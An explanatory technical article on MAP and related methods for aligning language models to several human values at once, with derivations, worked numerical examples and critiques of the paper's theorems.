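# MAP (Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette): aligning language models to chosen levels of several values

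## Aligning a model to several values: weights, limits or targets

MAP (Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette) is a method for adjusting a language model to several values at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The user sets a target level for each value, and MAP computes how much weight to give each one so that the model reaches those targets with as little change as possible. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), from the University of Minnesota and IBM Research, described the method in *MAP*, which they posted as a preprint in October 2024 and gave as an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

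### Reward models and the RLHF objective

The base model, which is the language model before alignment, is a probability distribution $p_0$ over the responses $y$ it might give to a prompt $x$. To move it toward a value such as harmlessness, developers need a way to score responses for that value. They usually have people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, then train a *reward model* $r(x,y)$ to predict the picks. The standard assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scoring scale has no natural zero.

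Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to score well without drifting too far:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim p}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the new model $p$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model $p_0$. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses from $p$, of $\log(p(y|x)/p_0(y|x))$, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. If the base model refuses some request half the time and the new model refuses it nine times in ten, the divergence for that prompt is about 0.37. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a model optimized too hard for the score ends up with high scores and poor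 text.

The best possible $p$ is $p(y|x)\propto p_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, which shifts the base model's probability toward responses with higher reward. Most of the methods below use this formula.

Reward models for different values can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is helpful in the narrow sense but harmful, while a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Milder conflicts are common. Wang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B-chat with one reward model at a time and found that a gain on one value could lower the *realized value level* of another, which is the average reward the model's responses receive for that value.

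In terms borrowed from economics, a *Pareto improvement* makes at least one value better and none worse, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes where no Pareto improvement is possible. A model can be improved without choosing between values until it reaches the frontier. Someone then has to choose, and proponents of weights, limits and targets disagree about what that person should have to specify.

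### Choosing weights

RLHF's objective takes a single reward. The easiest way to use it for several values is *linear scalarization*, which replaces that reward with a weighted sum of the values' rewards, $R=\sum_i\lambda_i r_i$. The weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and usually add up to 1.

Using a weighted sum has several advantages. The RLHF pipeline carries over unchanged. If every weight is positive, a model that maximises the sum also leaves no room for a Pareto improvement, since any such improvement would raise the sum, as Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. (With the KL penalty included, the same reasoning holds among models no farther from the base model.) Finally, every choice of weights yields some model, whereas a demand for near-perfect scores on three conflicting values may be impossible to meet. A user can ask for "mostly helpful, somewhat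 funny" and get the best model for that mix without knowing which levels are reachable.

Developers can also leave the choice of weights to the people it affects. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object to fixing the trade-off before training, because engineers then make the choice. They prefer to train a family of models and let each user pick from it afterwards.

A drawback of plain scalarization is that it needs a separate training run and stored model for each set of weights, and the grid of weights has to be fine because a small change in them can change the result a lot. Rame and colleagues avoid this with *rewarded soups*. They fine-tune one copy of the base model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the copies' parameters (the numbers inside the network) to get $\theta=\sum_i a_i\theta_i$. Parameters are often called "weights" too,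 but here that word always means the $\lambda$. Two values take two training runs, and varying the mix $a$ then gives every model in between with no further training.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks to trade off their rewards rests on two hypotheses: that a blended network scores at least as well on each reward as the same weighted average of the original networks' scores, and that the blends lie on the Pareto frontier. Rame and colleagues prove these approximately, and only for a simplified case; they test them experimentally in other cases. With LLaMA-7B and two reward models for summaries, the blends traced nearly the same frontier as separate training runs on weighted sums of the rewards. By hypervolume, a measure of the gap to an ideal point (lower is better here), the blended networks were slightly worse on news articles, 0.367 against 0.340, and slightly better on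 Reddit posts, 1.176 against 1.186. The method requires networks that start from the same pretrained model and doesn't work with networks trained from scratch.

Dropping reinforcement learning also saves compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the RLHF optimum to give the reward. If $p\propto p_0e^{r/\beta}$, then $r=\beta\log(p/p_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt, so developers can fit the language model directly to people's choices, with no separate reward model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO to a weighted sum. They train on the comparisons for one value and, in each pair, correct for how much the two responses differ on the others. If people found response A more helpful than B, but A scores far worse for harmlessness,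 the correction makes training push the model less strongly toward A. In theory the optimum is the same as for RLHF on the weighted sum, and training takes about a third of the compute. Each set of weights still needs its own training run.

Much of the later work lets users choose the weights when they run the model. Multi-objective decoding, which Lee and colleagues use as a point of comparison, runs one expert model per value side by side and mixes their next-word probabilities in the chosen proportions. This avoids blending parameters but requires running every expert for every word. Their own method, MAESTRO, trains a single model that takes the weights as part of the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). During training, an adversarial procedure keeps shifting the weights toward the mixes that the model currently handles worst. Training took 8.95 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what training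 one model per set of weights would have taken. With *MATO* (2026), the user also writes the objectives as plain descriptions, such as "use concise language", and gives each one a weight.

Two other recent methods don't require the user to set weights. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) argue that fixed weights are subjective and that results are sensitive to them. Their algorithm, PAMA, uses a closed-form rule to recompute the weights throughout training. They prove that it converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves all the values together, and they tested it on models from GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to LLaMA-2 7B. Stationarity is necessary for being on the frontier but doesn't guarantee it. The frontier also has many points, and users can't choose which one PAMA settles near.

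Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train a small network alongside the language model to propose weights for each prompt, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Setting weights per prompt fits the intuition that a question about medication and a request for a limerick call for different mixes of values. However, part of the small network's training signal comes from the reward scores of the language model's own responses, and a value on which a response already scores high gets a high reference weight. The weights therefore partly reflect the model's current behavior, which may differ from what a user wanted.

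### Setting limits

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, question what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" could mean, and note that users seldom state weights at all. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can also offset a great deal of harm. A developer who doesn't accept this trade-off will prefer to maximise helpfulness subject to a cap on harm.

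Dai and colleagues built the best-known version of this. Their annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which raised agreement among annotators (69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% for one overall ranking). The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness data. The cost model's score is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Ideally no response would have a positive cost, but that is hard to enforce in training, so the team capped the average cost instead. A model can stay within the cap and still occasionally give a harmful response.

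Training maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and the penalty $\lambda$ moves as training goes on:

1. Train the model a little with the current $\lambda$.
2. Measure the average cost of its responses.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is over the limit, lower it if the cost is under, and go back to step 1.

Over three rounds starting from the model Alpaca-7B, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't all be attributed to the moving penalty, because the later rounds also added new adversarial prompts and fresh human labels. The comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, is more informative about its effect. Training with very high or very low fixed penalties sacrificed one value for the other, and even the intermediate penalties (1 and 2) did worse than the moving penalty.

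Fixed weights can work in principle. Once the penalty settles, it is a fixed weight, and in the idealised problem, training with that weight from the start leads to the same optimum. The comparison shows that the right weight is hard to guess. It may also show that the path taken during training matters for real networks.

If the right penalty is just a number, why not compute it first? Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do exactly that. They object that moving penalties make training unstable, and that every update of the penalty means more training of a large model. Their method, CAN, has two stages. In the first, they collect responses from the base model, score them for reward and for safety, and store the scores. From the stored scores alone they solve a small convex problem for the penalties, with one unknown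 per limit. In the second stage they train the language model once, with those penalties fixed. (CAN adds $\lambda$ times a safety score, which comes to the same thing as subtracting $\lambda$ times a cost.)

This works because a developer can use the formula for the RLHF optimum to predict how a given penalty would reweight the base model's responses, and therefore the resulting average safety score. Testing a penalty takes some arithmetic and no training. Huang and colleagues state their limits as margins by which the aligned model's average safety score must exceed the base model's. To change the margin, a developer can solve the small problem again with the same scores.

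Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) avoid training altogether in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They find the penalty by binary search on a small calibration set, which works because the expected cost never rises as the penalty increases. They then sample several responses from the frozen base model and keep the one with the highest reward after the penalty. MAP has a variant that also chooses among sampled responses.

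Other researchers have kept the moving penalty and tried to fix it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain that training the model and adjusting the penalty are opposed optimizations, so simple updates can circle the solution without ever reaching it. For example, suppose one side chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ while the other chooses $y$ to minimise it, with the solution at $(0,0)$. With a step size of 0.1, each round of updates moves the pair about 0.5% farther from the solution, and after 100 rounds it is 64% farther away than at the start. Standard guarantees cover only the average over all rounds, but developers ship the last model. Li and colleagues correct each update with a prediction of the next. They prove that the last model then converges to the solution if it can be any distribution,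 and to somewhere near the solution if it is a neural network.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, aim to reduce memory use by training two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF trains (reward, cost and language model). They first train a language model by DPO on helpfulness comparisons and compute the reward from its probabilities. They then use that reward while training a second language model on harm comparisons, adjusting the penalty during training.

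Agnihotri and colleagues' method, MOPO, also works from pairwise comparisons, without reward scores. For each secondary value, it sets a floor on the probability that people prefer the model's response to a comparison response. Estimates of this probability from a finite dataset can be too high, so they apply the floor to a pessimistic estimate. They acknowledge that someone has to choose the floors well, and that badly chosen ones give a solution off the Pareto frontier.

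Limits can guard against needless refusals as well as harm. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, sets one cap on actionable help with harmful requests and another on refusals of benign ones. Without the second cap, a model could satisfy the first by refusing every request.

### Naming levels

MAP keeps the floors but treats no value as primary. It sets a floor for every value and, among the models that clear all of them, looks for the one with the least KL divergence from the base model. Wang and colleagues call the list of floors a *value palette*. They argue that a level is easier to name than a weight. In their example, a healthcare model has to be precise, easy to understand and harmless. A hospital could ask for a model "as harmless as the best fifth of its current responses" and check the result afterwards, but nobody there would have a view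 on whether $\lambda$ should be 0.8 or 2.3. The RLHF objective doesn't show which $\beta$ and which weights would improve every value, so the hospital would have to find them by trial and error.

This is plausible as a claim about people, but reward scores have no natural zero, so "harmlessness 1.7" is hardly clearer than "weight 0.4". That is presumably why Wang and colleagues suggest stating targets as quantiles of the base model's scores. A target at the 80th percentile means that the aligned model's average score should match the score that 80% of the base model's responses fall below. Unlike weights, a set of targets may be impossible to meet, so MAP has to check whether a palette is *feasible*, meaning that some model can meet all its targets at once.

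Whether targets are worth this trouble depends on whether a weighted sum can reach every trade-off worth having, and whether the computed weights deliver the levels that the user asked for. The first question matters for MAP because it ultimately computes a set of weights, so it shares any limits of weighted sums. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that weighted sums miss some worthwhile trade-offs. On synthetic data with a known frontier, models that they trained on a weighted mixture of two rewards missed large portions of it, while maximising one reward with a floor on the other came close. Wang and colleagues disagree and offer a proof that weighted sums are sufficient. On the second question, MAP and CAN both compute the weights from the base model's responses, assuming that training will reach the ideal distribution. Li and colleagues warn that a neural network may be unable to reach it.

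## How MAP turns target levels into weights

For $m$ values with reward models $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and a palette $c=(c_1,\dots,c_m)$, MAP looks for the model closest to the base model that meets every target:

$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot|x)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim p}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]\ge c_i\;\text{ for every } i$$

Like Safe RLHF's cap on cost, the targets apply only to averages.

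### Deriving the weights

For a single prompt, the solution takes a few lines of calculus. Wang and colleagues give each target a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$, which acts as a price for falling short of it. Another multiplier, $\eta$, makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$L=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}+\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(c_i-\sum_y p(y)\,r_i(y)\Big)+\eta\Big(\sum_y p(y)-1\Big)$$

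At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $p(y)$ is zero:

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}+1-\lambda\cdot r(y)+\eta=0$$

Here $\lambda\cdot r(y)$ is the weighted sum of the response's scores. Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p_\lambda(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot r(y)}$$

MAP multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\lambda\cdot r}$, then divides by the sum of these products over all responses. The result is the RLHF optimum with $\lambda\cdot r$ in place of $R/\beta$.

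To find the weights, substitute $p_\lambda$ back into $L$. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves the *dual problem*:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;g(\lambda)=-\log Z(\lambda)+\lambda\cdot c$$

This problem has one unknown per value, regardless of the number of responses. The function $g$ is concave, so any local maximum an algorithm finds is also a global maximum. Its slope in the direction of $\lambda_i$ is $c_i-\sum_y p_\lambda(y)\,r_i(y)$, the target minus the realized level. A value's weight should therefore go up when the value is below its target and down when it is above. A value that meets its target with a weight of zero keeps that weight.

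Safe RLHF moves its penalty by the same rule, but has to train the model between one step and the next. MAP, like CAN, can predict the realized level from the formula. (With many prompts, the exact dual averages $\log Z$ over the prompts. Wang and colleagues average $Z$ first and then take the logarithm, which can change the solution.)

### Earlier uses of the formula

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) had already used most of this method in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They set targets for the average of any measurable feature of a text and looked for the distribution closest to GPT-2 that met them. They got the same exponential formula and also computed $\lambda$ from samples of the base model. In one test, they started from a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and set a target of 50%. The network they trained to imitate the reweighted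 distribution reached about 36%. In another test, with a target of 40% for biographies of scientists, the share rose from 1.5% to about 20%. The tolerance they allowed when solving for $\lambda$ can explain at most about ten percentage points of either shortfall. They acknowledge that most of the difficulty lies in getting a network to match the distribution.

*Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023), which Wang and colleagues cite, used the formula to make generated text resemble human writing on nine measures of repetition, coherence, diversity and information content. To avoid training, Ji, Ke and colleagues drew 25 candidate continuations and picked one at random, with probability proportional to its exponential factor. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text, coherence was 62.5, compared with 62.3 for human writing, and diversity was 92.2, compared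 with 92.5.

Both teams required the averages to equal their targets, so a weight could be negative to lower an average that was too high. That makes sense for the share of biographies about women, but few people would want to make a model less harmless because it had exceeded its target. Ji and colleagues named inequality constraints and human values as future work. MAP addresses both and also checks whether the targets are reachable.

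### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each scoring 0 or 1 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The base model gives probability 0.4 to a response that is only helpful, 0.4 to one that is only harmless, 0.1 to one that is both and 0.1 to one that is neither, so both levels start at 0.5.

| Targets (helpful, harmless) | Weights | Only helpful | Only harmless | Both | Neither | Realized levels | KL divergence |
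|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0, 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6, none | 0.41, 0 | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.60, 0.44 | 0.020 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.62, 0.37 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.159 | 0.059 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.097 |

With a target for helpfulness alone, harmlessness drops to 0.44, because most of the extra probability goes to the response that is helpful but harmful. Just keeping harmlessness at 0.5 requires a weight of 0.37 on harmlessness. Raising both levels to 0.6 requires more than doubling the probability of the one response that is both helpful and harmless, and nearly five times as much KL divergence as raising helpfulness alone.

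The total of the weights matters as well as their ratio. In this example, weights of (0.1, 0.1) have the same ratio as (0.95, 0.95) but raise the two levels only to 0.51. Wang and colleagues' ICLR slides, however, illustrate MAP's output with "mix ratios" of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.

If we remove the response that is both helpful and harmless, each remaining response's two scores add up to at most 1, so the two average levels do too. The palette (0.6, 0.6) is therefore infeasible, although each target would be feasible on its own. If we run gradient ascent anyway, both levels rise toward 0.5 but stay at least 0.1 short of their targets, so the weights grow without bound.

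### Choosing a palette

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways of choosing targets. One is to use quantiles of the base model's scores. Even a target at the 50th percentile can change the model, because the median score can differ from the average. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, they set the targets for humor, helpfulness and harmlessness at the 50th percentile and held three measures of text quality steady. This required a weight of 2.53 on humor, compared with 0.23 on helpfulness and 0.28 on harmlessness. Presumably some very unfunny responses pulled the average humor score below the median.

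The other way works for rewards that come from a classifier, such as the logarithm of the probability that a response is harmless. To make harmlessness "20% more likely", the user sets the target at the current average plus $\log 1.2$, or about 0.18. Adding 0.18 to the average logarithm raises the geometric mean of the probabilities by 20%, but not necessarily their ordinary average. For example, if a model gives two responses equally often, and the classifier rates them 0.9 and 0.1, meeting the target raises the ordinary average from 0.50 to 0.57, a gain of about 13%. Wang and colleagues mention that the reward can be the probability itself, which avoids this problem. In either case, probabilities can't exceed 1, so a response's 0.9 probability of being harmless can't rise by 20%.

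### Checking the palette and repairing it

In practice MAP works from a pilot sample. Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts, had the base model respond once to each, and scored the responses with every reward model. With six values, that produces a table of 12,000 numbers. Gradient ascent on the dual then needs only the table:

1. Give each pilot response a share proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot r}$ at the current weights.
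2. Use these shares to compute the average score for each value.
3. Raise each weight if its average is below the target, lower it if the average is above, and go back to step 1.

(They actually adjust $\log\lambda$, which keeps the weights positive.)

The work per step is proportional to the number of values times the number of pilot responses. It doesn't depend on the size of the language model, because a model with 70 billion parameters would give a table of the same size as one with 1 billion. Model size does affect how long it takes to produce the pilot sample. Going by the paper's timings, generating and scoring 2,000 short responses from Llama2-7B-chat takes roughly ten minutes on one A100 GPU. After that, the user can try any number of palettes on the same table. In a test with 50 random palettes at a time, solving for the weights took about a second per palette, including repeated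 attempts with adjusted targets. The time hardly changed as the number of values went from two to six, but ambitious palettes were infeasible more often.

If the ascent doesn't converge, MAP treats the palette as infeasible. This can wrongly reject a feasible palette in at least two ways. First, the ascent may be slow, because the weights become very large near the edge of what is feasible. When Wang and colleagues raised the three targets for OPT-1.3B from the 50th to the 60th to the 70th percentile, the weight on humor rose from 2.53 to 6.30 to 12.77. At the 80th percentile, the check failed. Second, the pilot sample may miss rare responses. If the response that is both helpful and harmless had a probability of 1 in 2,000, a pilot sample of 2,000 responses to that prompt would miss it 37% of the time, and MAP would then wrongly treat (0.6, 0.6) as infeasible. That mistake may not matter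 much, since it is hard to move a model toward a response it rarely produces.

Wang and colleagues propose two repairs for a palette that fails the check. The first, interpolation, moves all the targets together back toward the base model's levels $c_0$. MAP sets $c'=c_0+\rho(c-c_0)$ and searches by repeated halving for the largest $\rho$ between 0 and 1 at which $c'$ passes the check. The second uses a priority order. MAP raises the most important value as far as possible, holds it there, and moves on to the next.

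The two repairs can give quite different models. In the example without the response that is both helpful and harmless, the base levels are 0.44 each after renormalising. Interpolating toward (0.6, 0.6) gives just under (0.5, 0.5). Putting helpfulness first gives about (0.56, 0.44), which leaves harmlessness at about its base level.

Interpolation also ends at the edge of the feasible set, where small gains require large increases in the weights. Reaching 0.49 on both values takes weights of 1.8, and reaching 0.499 takes 4.1, so a user would do better to stop a little short of the edge. The priority search, as printed, starts at the user's infeasible targets and only raises them, which can't make them feasible. It works if it starts from the base model's levels, which is probably what Wang and colleagues intended.

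### MAP-D: choosing among sampled responses

Once MAP has the weights, it has to produce responses with the right probabilities. MAP-D does this without changing the model. For each prompt, it draws $k$ responses from the base model, scores them with all the reward models, and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot r}$. With the weights (0.95, 0.95), $e^{\lambda\cdot r}$ is 6.7 for the response that is both helpful and harmless and 2.6 for one that is only helpful. If those are the two candidates, MAP-D picks the helpful and harmless one 72% of the time.

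With a finite number of candidates, the result shifts back toward the base model, because the candidates may not include good responses. In the four-response example with the palette (0.6, 0.6), each level reaches only 0.54 with two candidates, about 0.58 with eight, and about 0.59 with sixteen.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this selection rule for a single reward, and its results apply here because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a single reward. The KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the actual one falls in inverse proportion to the number of candidates, and no better rate is possible in general. Larger weights need more candidates. For a reward between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 with 14 candidates if the weight is 2, and with about 1,000 if the weight is 6. These are worst cases, but they suggest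 that a demanding palette could need far more than sixteen candidates.

Wang and colleagues tested different numbers of candidates with Llama2-7B-chat, on 1,000 prompts. The last three columns give the difference in average reward from the result with sixteen:

| Candidates | Minutes | Humor | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.9 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 15.9 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
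| 8 | 20.7 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 32.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight candidates did nearly as well as sixteen in about two-thirds of the time. This result compares eight candidates only with sixteen, so it doesn't show how far sixteen fall short of the targets.

### MAP-F: fine-tuning

MAP-F trains the model on the weighted reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. After training, the model needs to generate only one response per prompt, and no reward models have to run alongside it.

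The RLHF optimum depends on $R/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, so the training reward has to be $\beta\,\lambda\cdot r$ to produce the model that the palette specifies. Wang and colleagues prove this, but their algorithm uses $\lambda\cdot r$ without $\beta$, and they left PPO's settings at the software library's defaults apart from the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The sample code in *Human Value Alignment*, a course chapter from co-author Jie Ding's group, also uses $\lambda\cdot r$ and doesn't set a penalty strength. Unless $\beta$ is 1, training with $\lambda\cdot r$ aims at the wrong model. With $\beta=0.2$, the weights in the four-response example would act as if they were five times as large, and a fully trained model would reach 0.97 on both values instead of 0.6. A short training run might stop well before that, so it's hard to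 predict what levels a model trained this way will reach.

The choice between MAP-D and MAP-F depends partly on how many responses are needed. With six values on OPT-1.3B, MAP-D took 4 minutes to produce 100 responses and 107 minutes to produce 2,000. MAP-F took 27 and 30 minutes, nearly all of it for training. On these figures, MAP-F becomes faster overall after roughly 530 responses. For Llama2-7B-chat, MAP-D needed 160 minutes for 2,000 responses, about two and a half times as long per prompt as in the test of candidate numbers, a difference the team doesn't explain. The team didn't have enough GPU memory to fine-tune that model. All these responses were at most 50 tokens long, or a few sentences, so realistic answers would take longer. MAP-D has the advantage of being able to switch palettes from one prompt to the next, whereas MAP-F needs a new training run for each palette.

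### Aligning one value at a time

MAP can solve for the weights without holding all the reward models in memory at once, because they can score the pilot sample one after another. PPO training needs more memory because it uses every reward for each new response. If the reward models don't all fit, Wang and colleagues suggest aligning the model to one value at a time and cycling through the values repeatedly.

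One round of aligning to each value in turn usually isn't enough to reach all the targets. In the four-response example, aligning to helpfulness first brings it to 0.6. Aligning the resulting model to harmlessness then brings harmlessness to 0.6, but helpfulness falls to 0.51. Helpfulness is 0.57 after the second round, 0.59 after the third, and within 0.001 of its target after the fifth. Each step adjusts one weight and leaves the others fixed, so the procedure is coordinate ascent on the dual. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with six values on OPT-1.3B. One round fell short of the results from aligning to all six values together, and five rounds came close to them.

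Khalifa and colleagues describe a related shortcut for adding a target later. A developer can start from the distribution that meets the old targets and fit the old and new targets together. This gives the same result as starting over from the base model, but the old weights still have to change. In the example, the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.41 to 0.95 once harmlessness also has a target of 0.6.

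Cycling through the values saves memory but takes much longer. Five rounds of six values require thirty alignments. Aligning OPT-1.3B to a single value with MAP-F took about half an hour, so all thirty would take around 15 hours, compared with half an hour for aligning to all six values at once.

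## What MAP's theorems establish

Wang and colleagues support MAP with seven theorems. Several are stated more strongly than their proofs support, but most have a weaker version that is true and still useful.

### Is a weighted sum enough?

RLHF works with any reward function $R$, including one unrelated to the values' rewards $r_i$. In Theorem 3, Wang and colleagues claim that the value levels RLHF can reach with an arbitrary $R$ are exactly those it can reach with a non-negative weighted sum of the $r_i$, and exactly those MAP can reach. They conclude that weighted sums capture the entire Pareto frontier.

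The equality can't be right as stated. With a single value and $R=-r$, RLHF lowers the value's level below where it started. No non-negative weight can do this, because raising a lone value's weight never lowers its level. In the example with four responses, helpfulness and harmlessness both start at 0.5, and rewarding the negative of their sum takes both below 0.5. Non-negative weights can lower one of the two, as weighting helpfulness alone did, but never both. The aligned model maximises the weighted total of the levels minus the KL divergence from the base model. The base model's own divergence is zero, so the weighted total can't end up lower than it began.

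The proof starts with a model $q$ trained on an arbitrary reward, sets targets for MAP, and concludes that $q$ is MAP's solution. (As printed, the targets are the base model's own levels, which the base model already meets. Presumably they should be $q$'s levels.) But $q$ is only guaranteed to meet these targets. Another model may meet them with less divergence, or exceed some of them.

That is enough to prove something more useful:

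1. Let $q$ be any model, and use its realized levels as the palette $c$.
2. Since $q$ meets these targets, the palette is feasible.
3. MAP's solution has the least divergence of all the models that meet the targets, so its divergence is no greater than $q$'s.
4. It also meets the targets, so it does at least as well as $q$ on every value.

Some weighted sum therefore matches or beats $q$, whatever reward or training method produced it. The only exception is for palettes at the edge of the feasible set. For example, a model that always gives the response that is both helpful and harmless reaches (1, 1), which no finite weights can reach, although large enough ones come arbitrarily close.

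This argument assumes the aligned model can be any distribution. Suppose model A reaches levels of (0.9, 0.3) and model B reaches (0.3, 0.9). Choosing between A and B by a fair coin flip for each response gives (0.6, 0.6), with a divergence no greater than the average of A's and B's divergences. The frontier over all distributions therefore can't dip inward between A and B, and maximizing a weighted sum can reach every point on a frontier without dips.

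A network with a fixed architecture may not be able to reproduce the coin flip. Suppose it can only be A, B or a third model C with levels of (0.5, 0.5), and ignore the KL penalty. C is on this network's frontier because neither A nor B beats it on both values. But for any weights that add up to 1, the better of A and B scores at least 0.6 and C scores 0.5, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects C. A developer who searched the three models directly for one with at least 0.5 on both values would find C.

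Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that this happens in small linear networks that learn several regression tasks at once. When the hidden layer is narrower than the number of tasks, the tasks compete for capacity, and the achievable results form several surfaces that meet in valleys. In their example with three tasks and a hidden layer of width one, no choice of weights could reach the balanced solution because it lay in such a valley. They propose randomization as a remedy, which makes the coin flip available again. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

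Du and colleagues also warn that constrained alignment can stop being a convex problem once the model is a parametrized network, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relies on weighted sums to recover the full frontier only when the frontier is convex. Wang and colleagues write in an appendix that weighted sums find only solutions on the convex hull of the achievable outcomes. This is compatible with the repaired version of Theorem 3, because when all distributions are allowed, every point on the frontier lies on that hull. The theorem therefore covers the ideal distribution that MAP-D approximates, but not necessarily the networks that MAP-F trains. Agnihotri and colleagues could therefore also be right that models trained on weighted sums missed parts of a frontier.

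### The dual with many prompts

The proof of Theorem 1, which gives the formula for the weights, leaves out the prompt. Wang and colleagues write that the general case follows "without essential difficulty". There is a difficulty, though. An aligned model can change its responses but not the prompts that people send, so the probabilities have to add up to 1 separately for each prompt. Each prompt then has its own normalizing constant $Z(x,\lambda)$, and the correct dual averages the logarithms:

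$$g_{\text{exact}}(\lambda)=\lambda\cdot c-\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z(x,\lambda)\big],\qquad g_{\text{MAP}}(\lambda)=\lambda\cdot c-\log\mathbb{E}_x\big[Z(x,\lambda)\big]$$

Huang and colleagues derive the average of logarithms for CAN, with extra terms for their main reward and $\beta$. MAP's version is the correct dual of a different problem, in which the model can also change how often each prompt occurs. The model can then appear to meet a target by giving easy prompts more weight.

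Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and every response to the first scores 1 while every response to the second scores 0. Any model's average score is then 0.5. For a target of 0.8, MAP's dual is $0.8\lambda-\log\frac{e^\lambda+1}{2}$, which has its maximum at $\lambda=\ln 4\approx1.39$, so MAP accepts the palette as feasible. The exact dual is $0.8\lambda-0.5\lambda=0.3\lambda$, which grows without bound and so correctly marks the target as infeasible.

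MAP also misses the target in less extreme cases. Suppose the base model gives a harmless response 90% of the time to one prompt and 10% of the time to the other, and the target is 0.6. MAP computes a weight of 0.41, which raises the shares to 93% and 14%, for an average of only 0.54. Reaching 0.6 takes a weight of 1.03. When there is one value and responses score either 0 or 1, MAP's predicted level is always at least as high as the real one. This overestimate may be one reason why MAP misses some of its targets in tests.

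Theorem 4's ceiling on feasible targets is too high for the same reason. The theorem uses the highest score that any response to any prompt can get, which is 1 in the two-prompt example. The real ceiling is the average of each prompt's best score, which is 0.5 in that example.

MAP can't use the correct formula with its pilot sample, which has only one response per prompt. The logarithm of a single $e^{\lambda\cdot r}$ is $\lambda\cdot r$, so the dual would become linear in $\lambda$ and MAP would reject any target above the sample's average. Huang and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 64 times as many as in MAP's pilot sample. They found that about 600 prompts were enough, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the computed penalties tended to be too high, especially for strict limits. With the full sample, CAN predicted the safety gains of the models they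 then trained quite well, though they tested only one limit at a time.

### How the weights depend on the targets

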